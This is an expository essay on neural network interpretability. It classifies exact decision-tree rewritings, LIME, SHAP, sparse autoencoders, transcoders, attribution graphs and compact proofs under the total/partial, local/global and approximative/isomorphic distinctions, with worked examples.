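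The tree therefore explains only part of what the network does, so in Erasmus and colleagues' terms its interpretation is both local and isomorphic. Monke and colleagues suggest two remedies. A program can add a missing path when a new input needs it, but it has to keep the original network to compute that path. It could also remove only the branches that no input could reach. This would make the tree exact for every input but take much more time and memory.

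New inputs should rarely fall outside the known regions in a network with 266 patterns and 20,000 training points. In a network with millions of units, almost every new image might have its own pattern, and a pruned tree would then amount to a list of the training images.

### Exact credits as a test of LIME and SHAP

Each leaf of an exact tree gives the weight of every input, and Monke and colleagues use these weights to check other methods. They distinguish an input's effect from its contribution. The effect is the weight, the amount the output changes when the input rises by one. The contribution is the weight times the input's value. For the absolute value network and the input −3, the effect is −1 and the contribution is 3.

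For the network trained on the absolute value, RENTT recovered the expected effects, 1 and −1. The contributions from SHAP and BreakDown were all about 0.5 lower than RENTT's. BreakDown fixes the inputs one after another at their actual values and credits each with the resulting change in the average prediction. SHAP and BreakDown measure from the average output, which was 0.5 here, while RENTT measures from the constant term of the leaf's formula, which is 0. An input of 0.25 therefore gets about 0.25 from RENTT and −0.25 from SHAP. LIME's contributions formed plateaus whose shape depended on its settings.

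Monke and colleagues report the gaps as a percentage of the typical size of the credits. On the absolute value, the gap is 199% for SHAP and 153% for LIME. SHAP's gap comes almost entirely from the baseline. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, SHAP's credits have an average size of 0.25, and a constant difference of 0.5 is 200% of that.

| Task | Gap between exact contributions and LIME, SHAP or BreakDown |
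|---|---|
| Absolute value | 153% to 199% |
| Diabetes progression and house prices | 332% to 549% |
| Four classification tasks | 1,696% to 10,379% |

An input's exact contribution and its SHAP credit can differ and both be right, as a linear function shows. Suppose the output is 4 times one input plus some other terms, and that this input is 0.6 for one person and 0.5 on average. Its contribution, the whole share of the output that comes from this input, is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Its SHAP credit, the part that distinguishes this person from the average, is 4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.4. On such a linear function, SHAP's values differed from the exact contributions by 383%.

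The classification results probably involve another mismatch. A leaf's formula gives the network's raw score for a class, which can be any size, and the network then converts the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. If LIME and SHAP explain the probabilities, as the small credits they assign suggest, part of a 10,000% gap comes from comparing different quantities.

Monke and colleagues conclude that existing methods systematically fail to capture the true importance of features, though they also warn that such a comparison can favour one's own idea of importance. The data support the warning better than the conclusion. RENTT's contributions are exact for one meaning of importance, but SHAP uses another, so the large percentages don't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors in SHAP.

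Another test does not depend on what importance means. LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only a model's outputs, so a network and its exact tree should get the same credits, apart from the effects of random sampling. On the absolute value function, LIME's credits for the two differed by 2%, and those of SHAP and BreakDown by almost nothing. But on three of the classification tasks, all with more than two classes, BreakDown's credits differed by more than 200%. Random sampling alone seems unlikely to produce gaps that large, so perhaps the methods received the two models' outputs in different forms.

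### Does a perfect explanation make the network redundant?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". A black box is a model that is too complicated for any person to comprehend, or one that its owner keeps secret. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly argues that an explanation that fully captured how a black box decides would make the same predictions, so it could replace the black box.

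Put this way, the argument needs only functional equivalence. But Rudin also shows how little matching predictions can reveal, using the example of COMPAS, a secret commercial model that many American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. An explanation could match nearly all of a model's predictions and still give the wrong reason for them, so a faithful explanation of why the model makes its predictions needs structural correspondence.

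The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. If someone proved that a network of forty units computes the absolute value, we could throw the network away, but we would still have learned from the proof what the network did. Rudin grants that the original model would be interpretable in such a case. This is close to the view of Erasmus and colleagues, who call a network interpretable if someone can provide an interpretation of an explanation that involves it. The disagreement is then about whether large networks have exact forms that people can read, and the tree with 7.6 million nodes supports Rudin on that point.

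An explanation that covers only some of the inputs can also be completely faithful without replacing the model. For the bank that approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, the explanation "The bank approves everyone with a high income" is always true but does not reveal the rule about guarantors. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method that chooses such explanations for models made of logical rules. Each explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant's case, and together the explanations reveal as little as possible about the rest of the model, to keep competitors from copying it.

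Rudin advises training a readable model from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. This approach works best when the inputs already mean something to people, as age does and pixels do not. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images, but expects that designers can build some interpretability into those networks too.

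### What an exact rewriting teaches its reader

Someone who reads the exact tree of a very small network learns everything about its behaviour. If the tree is "x if x is positive, −x otherwise", for example, the reader can predict the output for any input and see why the graph bends at zero.

For a larger network, the useful part of the tree is the leaf that applies to a given case. Its weights are already available as the gradients that a saliency map displays, but the tree and OpenBox add the conditions under which those weights hold. If a bank used a small network, an applicant could work out how much more she would have to earn to get the loan, and check whether the weights would still be valid at that income. Monke and colleagues leave explanations of this kind for future work.

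Engineers can learn things about the network that they can't learn from its accuracy. RENTT counts the training examples in each region, so they can find regions where the network had few examples to learn from. Monke and colleagues also found that some of their networks were completely linear, so a much simpler model would have worked as well.

Exactness helps the radiologist much less. The leaf for one patient's mammogram would hold about 50,000 weights, one per pixel, with millions of conditions attached. She could see from the weights exactly how the score responds to a tiny change in any pixel, but not whether the network had recognised fibrous tissue. The next patient's image would almost certainly belong to a different leaf.

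## Are the three distinctions independent of one another?

The leaf of an exact tree that applies to one mammogram is local because it covers only some of the network's outputs, and isomorphic because it gives those outputs exactly. If the three distinctions were independent, every combination would be possible, giving eight kinds of interpretation. Erasmus and colleagues do not check all eight. When we do, we find that two are impossible under their definitions, and several others are possible only if we read the definitions generously.

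### Eight combinations

The labels describe a step from one explanation to another, so a method's labels depend on where it starts. In the table, methods that explain a model start from an explanation of all its outputs. The table also counts an output as explained if the new model comes close to it, which the definitions do not strictly allow.

| Method | Total or partial | Local or global | Approximative or isomorphic | Reason |
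|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tree | partial | global | isomorphic | same outputs, new premises |
| Distilled tree | partial | global | approximative | nearly the same outputs, new premises |
| One linear piece of a ReLU network | total | local | isomorphic | exact, but only for some inputs |
| LIME | total | local | approximative | weighted sum fitted around one input |
| Renamed variable | total | global | isomorphic | same fact in new words |
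| Density in place of whiteness | total | global | approximative | related claim, close for most images |
| SHAP | total | local | a mixture | exact for one output, not for altered inputs |
| Shorter proof | partial | global | neither | same theorem, no model to replace |
| None | partial | local | isomorphic | contradiction |
| None | partial | local | approximative | contradiction |

SHAP fits the third distinction badly. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features, the credits of 3 and 3 add up exactly to the output. But if we set one feature to its background value of zero, the remaining credit is still 3, while the model returns 0.

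Whether SHAP is local or global is also unsettled. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* cites the SHAP paper under both local and global interpretability, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a review, describes SHAP as providing both. Researchers can use the credits SHAP assigns for one output or average them over a dataset, but these are two interpretations that explain different things.

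### Why a partial interpretation cannot be local

The total/partial and global/local distinctions are not independent. A partial interpretation leaves the explanandum unchanged, while a local one explains only a proper subset of it, so no interpretation can be both partial and local. If "local" also allowed the whole set, as Erasmus and colleagues' wording does, the distinctions would still depend on each other, because every partial interpretation would be local.

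This seems to conflict with the earlier loan example, where SHAP's list of reasons for one refusal was partial. If the applicant starts from a full explanation of her own refusal, the list is both partial and global, because it explains the same decision as the full explanation. If she starts from an explanation of all the bank's decisions, the same list is total and local.

In *Interpretability and Unification*, a later reply to a critic, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) write of "methods such as local, partial, and approximative interpretation". The phrase is consistent with their definitions if it lists three kinds of method, but it would contradict them if it described a single method.

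### Approximation without a new explanandum

Erasmus and colleagues distinguish approximation from isomorphism only for total interpretations. But a decision tree that exactly matches a network's outputs need not change the explanandum. Erasmus and colleagues also describe the alternative model as replacing the network in the explanans, which is a partial interpretation if the outputs stay the same.

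An approximating model can also leave the explanandum unchanged. The tree with four leaves returns 0.75 for every input between 0.5 and 1, and the absolute value network also returns exactly 0.75 for the input 0.75. Given that the two agree there, the tree explains the network's original output with new premises, although it is wrong for the input 0.9.

### When the outputs are only close

The line fitted to the absolute value network between −1 and 3 gives 1.25 for the input 1, while the network gives 1. The original explanation did not explain the statement "The output was 1.25", so strictly, the statements the line explains are not a subset of those the original explained. For this reason, LIME usually fails the definition of "local", although it is the standard example of a local method.

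A distilled tree has the same problem. If it matches a network's grades on 960 of 1,000 scans, then strictly speaking it explains only those 960. They are a proper subset of the scans, so the definition makes the tree local, although nearly everyone in the field would call it a global surrogate.

The renamed variable raises a different problem, because the old and new conclusions state the same fact in different words. If we compare facts, the explanandum has not changed and the interpretation is partial. If we compare sentences, the new conclusion is neither the old one nor part of it, so the interpretation is neither local nor global.

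### The smallest repair

All of these results come from working through the definitions. Three changes would remove most of the trouble:

1. An explanandum changes if it covers different cases or describes them in different terms, and any such change makes the interpretation total. It is local only if it covers fewer cases.
2. An output counts as explained if the new model comes within a stated error of it.
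3. Approximation and isomorphism apply to partial interpretations as well as total ones.

The table gives an example of each of the six possible kinds. The error has to be stated as a number, because even a single-leaf tree that always returns 0.5 is within 0.5 of the absolute value network for every input between −1 and 1.

We could fill the two empty rows by letting "partial" mean that an interpretation is about the network's outputs, however few it covers. LIME would then be partial and local. But a partial interpretation could fail to answer the original question, and answering that question is the main reason for wanting one. It seems better to accept that making an explanation local is one way of changing what it explains.

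More popular classifications have similar gaps. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) sort methods for explaining AI that analyses tissue samples along three axes. The explanation may be part of the model's own computation (intrinsic) or come from a separate procedure after training (post hoc). The method may depend on the model's internals or use only its inputs and outputs. Its scope may be local or global.

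They call the axes independent, though most methods in their field are post hoc, model-specific and local. One combination is impossible here too, because a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot be part of the model's own computation. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, calls such dimensions "mostly independent" and notes that the distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic applies only to post hoc methods.

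### Is a picture of what a unit detects local?

Erasmus and colleagues classify heatmaps and feature-detector visualisation as local and approximate. A heatmap marks the parts of an input that mattered most. A heatmap of one prediction is local relative to all the network's outputs. Heatmaps made by greying out patches of the input are approximate, but those that show gradients in a ReLU network are not, because the gradients are the exact weights of the linear piece that contains the input.

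A common way to visualise a feature detector is to search for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. For inputs between −1 and 1, the search returns 1 for the positive unit and −1 for the negative unit.

Other papers call this global. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) groups the technique with methods that infer general statements about what a network has learned. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) gives visualising a hidden unit's preferred pattern as a typical global example, and *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* lists feature visualisation as global and saliency maps as local.

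On the subset definition, whether the picture is local or global depends on what the original explanation explained. If it explained only the network's outputs, the response of a hidden unit is not among them, and the picture is neither local nor global. If it was a mechanist explanation of what every unit does, one unit's behaviour is a subset, and Erasmus and colleagues are right to call the picture local. But the picture is then local in a different way from a heatmap, because it covers one part of the network for all inputs, whereas a heatmap covers the whole network for one input.

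The label "approximate" is harder to defend. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 0.9) also responds most strongly to 1 in this range, so it would get the same picture as the positive unit. But for the input 0.5, it returns 0, while the positive unit returns 0.5. The picture shows where the response peaks but doesn't estimate the response to other inputs.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes the scope of the evidence from the scope of its interpretation. Heatmaps of individual cat and dog photographs are local evidence, but a researcher who groups the highlighted parts into ears and tails across the whole dataset interprets that evidence globally.

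Erasmus and colleagues also classify a framework by David Watson and Luciano Floridi, which scores proposed explanations for accuracy, simplicity and relevance, as total and approximate. Neither label seems necessary. Relevance, as they describe it, depends on whether the factors cited are responsible for the output being explained, so that output can stay the same and the interpretation need not be total. A proposed explanation could also be perfectly accurate, so it need not be approximate. The framework is a way of choosing between interpretations, and any of the six kinds could be chosen.

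### What other classifications capture

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates transparency, which is about how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which is about what else people can learn from it. A model can be transparent because a person can go through every calculation in a reasonable time, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because researchers understand the training algorithm, for instance by proving that it always reaches the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can follow them.

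Lipton's scheme considers how much work a reader must do to understand a model, which the three distinctions leave out. An exact tree with one question and an exact tree with 7.6 million nodes are both partial, global and isomorphic. Lipton also notes that a tree can have a vast number of nodes but short paths, so a reader may easily follow one prediction even when the whole tree is impossible to grasp. But Lipton's division does not separate exact trees from distilled ones by how well they match the network, since both are post hoc. Lipton grants that the division "is not absolute", because some post hoc methods are meant to discover what a model's parameters do.

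Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish mechanistic interpretation, which explains how a model's operations solve a task, from functional interpretation, which explains how its inputs and outputs are related. The square-root rule for the absolute value network is only a functional interpretation, while the sign rule is also mechanistic, yet both can be called "isomorphic". Wetzel and colleagues also distinguish methods that check for a concept the researcher already has in mind from methods that discover a new one. TCAV only checks, because the user has to supply the concept.

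A functional account's outputs need not resemble the network's. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) looks for a readable formula among all the functions that contain the same information as an output unit. If the unit computes |x|, the formula could be x², because we can calculate either from the other. But for the input −3, the unit gives 3 and x² gives 9. So x² does not approximate the unit's output, and it is isomorphic only if we allow a translation between the two sets of outputs.

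*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* requires a translation to preserve validity, which gives a test of success that the three distinctions lack. Read literally, the requirement excludes local interpretations as well as approximations. For example, a formula for positive inputs only has no counterpart to the statement "the output for −3 is 3". The taxonomy relaxes the requirement to allow approximations that keep the system's validity "as much as possible", but this version doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

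The closest rival scheme is from Räz (2024), who in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* sorts explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. Either can be the system in the world, the dataset, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, or the training procedure. A saliency map uses the model to explain an output, while LIME, which only needs to run the model, uses the function. Räz's scheme therefore separates these two methods, though both are local.

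Räz uses the scheme to correct a common argument that people affected by a decision have no use for a model's inner workings. A loan applicant may not want an explanation of the model, but an explanation of why she was refused may still have to draw on its inner workings. The scheme has no measure of error, because it classifies explanations individually and does not compare them.

Many methods also combine several steps. *GFGE* notes that hybrid methods can have several valid labels and proposes recording each operation in order, with its sources and assumptions. The three distinctions work well when applied to each step in such a record. Suppose a program turns a small image classifier into an exact tree, picks the leaf for one image and keeps only the ten largest weights. The first step is partial, global and isomorphic, the second is total, local and isomorphic, and the third is approximative.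 The whole chain is total, local and approximative, like LIME, but we can see from the record that all the error came from dropping weights in the last step.

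## Which kinds of interpretation do current studies of language models produce?

Erasmus and colleagues developed their three distinctions with image classifiers in mind. Much of the research on how networks work internally now concerns language models, which take text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a probability for every possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the computation that leads from the text to these probabilities. Its methods usually combine several steps, so we have to classify each step separately.

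A language model is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the activations, and each layer adds to these numbers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of units that works on each token separately. A complete explanation of one output follows all these numbers through all the layers, which makes it too long for anyone to read.

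### Features in place of units

The units make poor building blocks for a shorter explanation. In the earlier experiment with a hundred rare inputs and forty units, some units handled several inputs at once, and a unit in a language model likewise tends to respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations with features instead. It has many more features than there are activations, but only a few are active for any one token. Researchers build one in these steps:

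1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the activations h at one layer.
2. Compute the features z = ReLU(W₁h + b), a list that is often 4 to 16 times as long as h.
3. Reconstruct the activations as W₂z, which adds up one fixed direction for each active feature, multiplied by that feature's value.
4. Adjust W₁, W₂ and b to lower the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the features' values.

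The factor λ sets the balance between fidelity and comprehensibility, as it did for decision trees. A high λ leaves few features active, which makes the description short but the reconstruction poor. It also makes the remaining features too weak. For example, if a feature's true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, training minimises (1 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 0.9. Many newer SAEs avoid this weakening by keeping the k largest features and setting the rest to zero. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly choose a k between 32 and 150.

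If we replace the original activations with the reconstruction and run the remaining layers, the outputs are close to the original model's on most text. Like a distilled tree, this interpretation is partial, global, approximative and unstable. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. The features are therefore one of several workable descriptions of the activations.

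### What the unexplained remainder costs

To measure how much the SAE misses, researchers insert the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts the next token. They use the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A standard score is the share of loss recovered, which *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as

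(loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "with zeros" means that all the activations at that layer are zero. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the SAE is 3.2 and the loss with zeros is 12. The score is 8.8/9, or 98%. This looks excellent, but mainly because a model with a blank layer is so bad. The plain increase in loss, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses under the name "splice cost", is 0.2, and it means that the probability of the right token has fallen by about 18% in a typical case. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can harm a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to a tenth.

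How closely an SAE matches a model's activations can differ from how closely it preserves the model's behaviour. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it recovered more of the model's performance. In the smallest model, the SAEs recovered most of the performance at the first two layers, much less at the next few, and more again at later layers.

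How much inserting SAEs lowers a model's performance also depends on the text. *Line of Sight* (2025) inserted SAEs into a model that handles both images and text. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell slightly when the SAEs replaced only the activations for image tokens. It fell almost to chance when they replaced the activations for all tokens, probably because the SAEs were trained on captions with simple instructions and the test used harder multiple-choice questions.

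### A transcoder for the absolute value network

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder has the same design but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that returns the absolute value of many inputs, using one unit for the positive values and one for the negative values of each input. The transcoder learned exactly these pairs. Olah then repeated one example, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this example as a whole and produces its whole output, although the network has no such unit. Training favors the extra feature because it penalizes one active feature less than three.

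A feature of this sort could compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to the first three outputs. For the recurring example (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct, so comparing outputs on that input would reveal no error. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives 0.9 for all three.

Olah's remedy was to also compare Jacobians, the tables of slopes that show how each output responds to each input. For the network, the second input has no effect on the first output, but for the extra feature it has as much effect as the first input. When Olah penalised differences between the two Jacobians during training, the extra feature disappeared. Olah doubts that the Jacobians should match perfectly in larger models, because units that handle several things at once blur the slopes.

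Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found signs of the same problem in real language models. They searched 13 public transcoders for features that line up with a single MLP unit. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. These features matched the slopes of the MLP and tended to reappear in a newly trained transcoder. Most of the other features did neither. In one transcoder with about a million features, only some 22,000 had a close match in a second training run.

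Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the most active units of each MLP and a small trained correction. It matched the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Transcoders were much better than single units at picking out particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, and the best unit in almost none. Transcoders can thus give a reader concepts that no single unit represents, but the MLP may not compute with those concepts.

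### Exact on one prompt

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a transcoder produces a replacement model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for a small 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts.

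The study used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Easy prompts would have raised the figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from a much narrower task.

To explain the model's answer to one particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues remove the differences in three steps:

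1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every earlier one, and the factors by which it rescales its activations.
2. Run the replacement model with these values frozen.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's.

All activations and outputs now equal the original's. The freezing also makes one feature's direct effect on another equal to the first feature's activation times a weight, so researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph, with arrows from the tokens through the features to the output. They then remove the least influential nodes. Typically a tenth of the nodes remain, and the share of behaviour explained falls by only about 20%.

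As an explanation of all the model's outputs, the graph is total, local and, in one sense, isomorphic. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the graph matches the model only on the given input, since the error terms belong to that input. A leaf of an exact tree is correct for a whole region of inputs. Without the error terms and the freezing, the replacement model is global because it covers every prompt, but with 50% agreement it is a rather loose approximation.

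### How much of the match comes from the features?

The exact match proves nothing about the features, because a transcoder that always returned zero would also match the original perfectly, with the error terms making up the whole difference. Researchers therefore measure how much influence passes through features instead of error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two scores for this. The completeness score is the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from something other than an error term, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their importance. The replacement score is the share of influence from the tokens to the output that never passes through an error term.

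Suppose every node gets 80% of its influence from features or tokens and 20% from error terms. The completeness score is 0.8 however deep the graph is. The replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if the paths have two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if they have four. For one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for separate transcoders at each layer, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Cross-layer graphs tend to have shorter paths. Graphs made with *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, score about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on two small public models.

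Circuits with short paths can leave out steps that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a hand-built network with two layers and four on/off inputs. The first layer checks whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make the answer "true". The network's answer depends on its second layer, but the transcoder's circuit omits that step.

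The sparsity penalty encourages the transcoder to skip steps. One feature that contributes with strength 1 to two layers adds about 1.41 (√2) to the penalty, while two separate features add 2. So a high replacement score may partly reflect skipped steps. The evidence from real models is indirect. In Gemma 2, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while with a separate transcoder for each layer it was spread fairly evenly over the layers.

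Ameisen and colleagues' explanation is exact for the prompt as given but becomes approximate once features are altered. They tested their graphs by altering features and observing the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with every further layer.

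Because attention is frozen, the graphs also do not show why the model attends to particular words. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread adds the causes of attention to the graphs.

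### Putting features into words

Readers can't tell what a node such as "feature 4,107 in layer 12" represents, so researchers label each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues had their model complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it did with "DAG". In the labelled graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for saying D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to "say DAG". Replacing numbers with labels changes the terms of the conclusion, just as replacing v with "white tissue" did, so this step is total. Researchers also need separate evidence that the labels fit.

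One way to test a label is to use it to predict when the feature will be active. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 MLP units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each unit's activations from its label alone, and the score was essentially the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 units, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

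The absolute value network shows how strict such a score is. If the positive unit is labeled "active when the input is positive", a reader might predict 1 for positive inputs and 0 for others. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, these predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with the unit's activation. The correlation is below 1 because the label correctly describes when the unit is active but omits that its activation grows with the input.

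A label based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly can also look better than it is, because it may fit those examples and miss what the unit does the rest of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a test in which a language model has to tell apart texts that activate different features. Units did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

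Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, so the label "say 'during'" would not fully fit any feature. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that is inactive on "short", because a feature for that particular word is active instead. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand before labelling them, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. Either way, the labelled graph is total, local and approximative, even though the unlabelled graph matched the model exactly.

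### Do the steps match as well as the outputs?

Researchers have recovered complete mechanisms in small networks. A well-known case from 2023 is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers a and b on a clock with 113 positions. They found that it represents each number as an angle, using a few different rotation speeds w, and combines the angles with the school identity

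cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The score for each possible answer c is then a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). For the correct c, every term equals 1. If the network used only the slowest speed, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, so the network needs several speeds to separate the two clearly. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for these speeds, the predictions became much worse, while removing the other components did not make them worse.

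This account covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers and explains how the network gets its answers. Mechanisms in large models are messier. For example, to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combines features for the rough size of the sum with features that encode that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The weights between transcoder features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle they could give a global account of such mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues used them to give one for two-digit addition, but elsewhere they found the weights difficult to interpret, because unrelated features also have large weights between them.

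Researchers can test claims about a network's structure with causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. A researcher proposes a simple rule and matches each of its steps to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces the value of one part with its value from a run on a different input, makes the same replacement in the matching step of the rule, and checks whether the network and the rule still give the same output.

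Two rules for computing the absolute value show why this is useful. One adds the results of the positive and negative units, and the other picks the larger result. They agree on every ordinary input, because one of the two results is zero. If we run the network on −3 but give the positive unit the value it has for the input 5, the network returns 5 + 3 = 8. The rule that adds also gives 8, but the rule that picks the larger gives 5 and so fails the test.

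The result of the test still depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. The square-root rule has one intermediate step, the square of the input. If we match that step to both units together and take both values from the run on 5, the network returns 5 and the rule gives √25 = 5. The rule passes the test, although it misdescribes the individual units.

Good performance is weaker evidence for a circuit than surviving such swaps. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* notes that researchers have obtained good performance on vision tasks by selecting parts of networks whose weights were random. The selection itself produced the performance, so a procedure that searches for a circuit may create one. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, whether it is sufficient, and whether it affects anything else.

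### Short proofs and short descriptions

Another way to test an understanding of a network is to use that understanding in a proof. The compact proofs mentioned earlier, by Jason Gross and colleagues, are about small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Without any insight into how such a network works, the only way to prove its accuracy would be to run it on every list, and there are 16,777,216 lists of four numbers from 0 to 63.

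Suppose training left the absolute value network's positive unit with an output 1% too large and its negative unit with an output 2% too small. We could run the network on all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 and find an average error of 1.5%, leaving out zero. Or we could look only at the weights. If we don't know how the units work together, we have to allow for both errors at once, so we can guarantee only that the error is at most 3%. If we know that only one unit is on at a time, we can guarantee at most 2%. Understanding how the units work together gives us a better guarantee for the same effort, but only the full set of runs gives the exact average.

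Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for writing compact proofs of a model's performance. Their main obstacle was error without structure. If a network has a thousand copies of each unit, each off by 2% in a random direction, the errors nearly cancel, leaving a combined error of about 0.06%, but a proof that doesn't check each copy has to allow for 2%. In a deep network, these allowances multiply from layer to layer. A compact proof is a total interpretation, since it replaces particular outputs with a guaranteed level of performance.

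Proof length is one measure of how much a person has compressed a network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build on the idea that someone who understands a phenomenon has a shorter description from which they can reproduce the observations and predict new ones. "Distance from zero" is such a description for a table of 2,001 inputs and outputs. A zip file also reproduces the table, but nobody learns anything from it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the compression has to help people understand. Their account therefore depends on the reader, as Erasmus and colleagues' definition does.

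Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network's internal steps already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their version of structural correspondence, "explanatory faithfulness", requires the explanation's intermediate activations to match the network's closely at every layer.

But matching activations is not enough. The lookup-table transcoder reproduced the activations at both layers of the hand-built network while leaving out the step between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be causal, a requirement that rules out the lookup table.

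### From the result to the model

How much a user may infer about a large model depends on which of these results they have.

| Result | Kind | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE or transcoder inserted in the model | partial, global, approximative | roughly how the model behaves on similar text, with a known loss |
| Attribution graph with error terms | total, local, isomorphic | which features probably led to this output, if error terms carry little |
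| Labelled graph | total, local, approximative | a hypothesis in words about this output, to test by altering features |
| Circuit that passes swaps on all inputs | partial, global, isomorphic | how the network will respond to new inputs and to damage |
| Compact proof | total, global, neither | a guaranteed minimum performance on the stated inputs |

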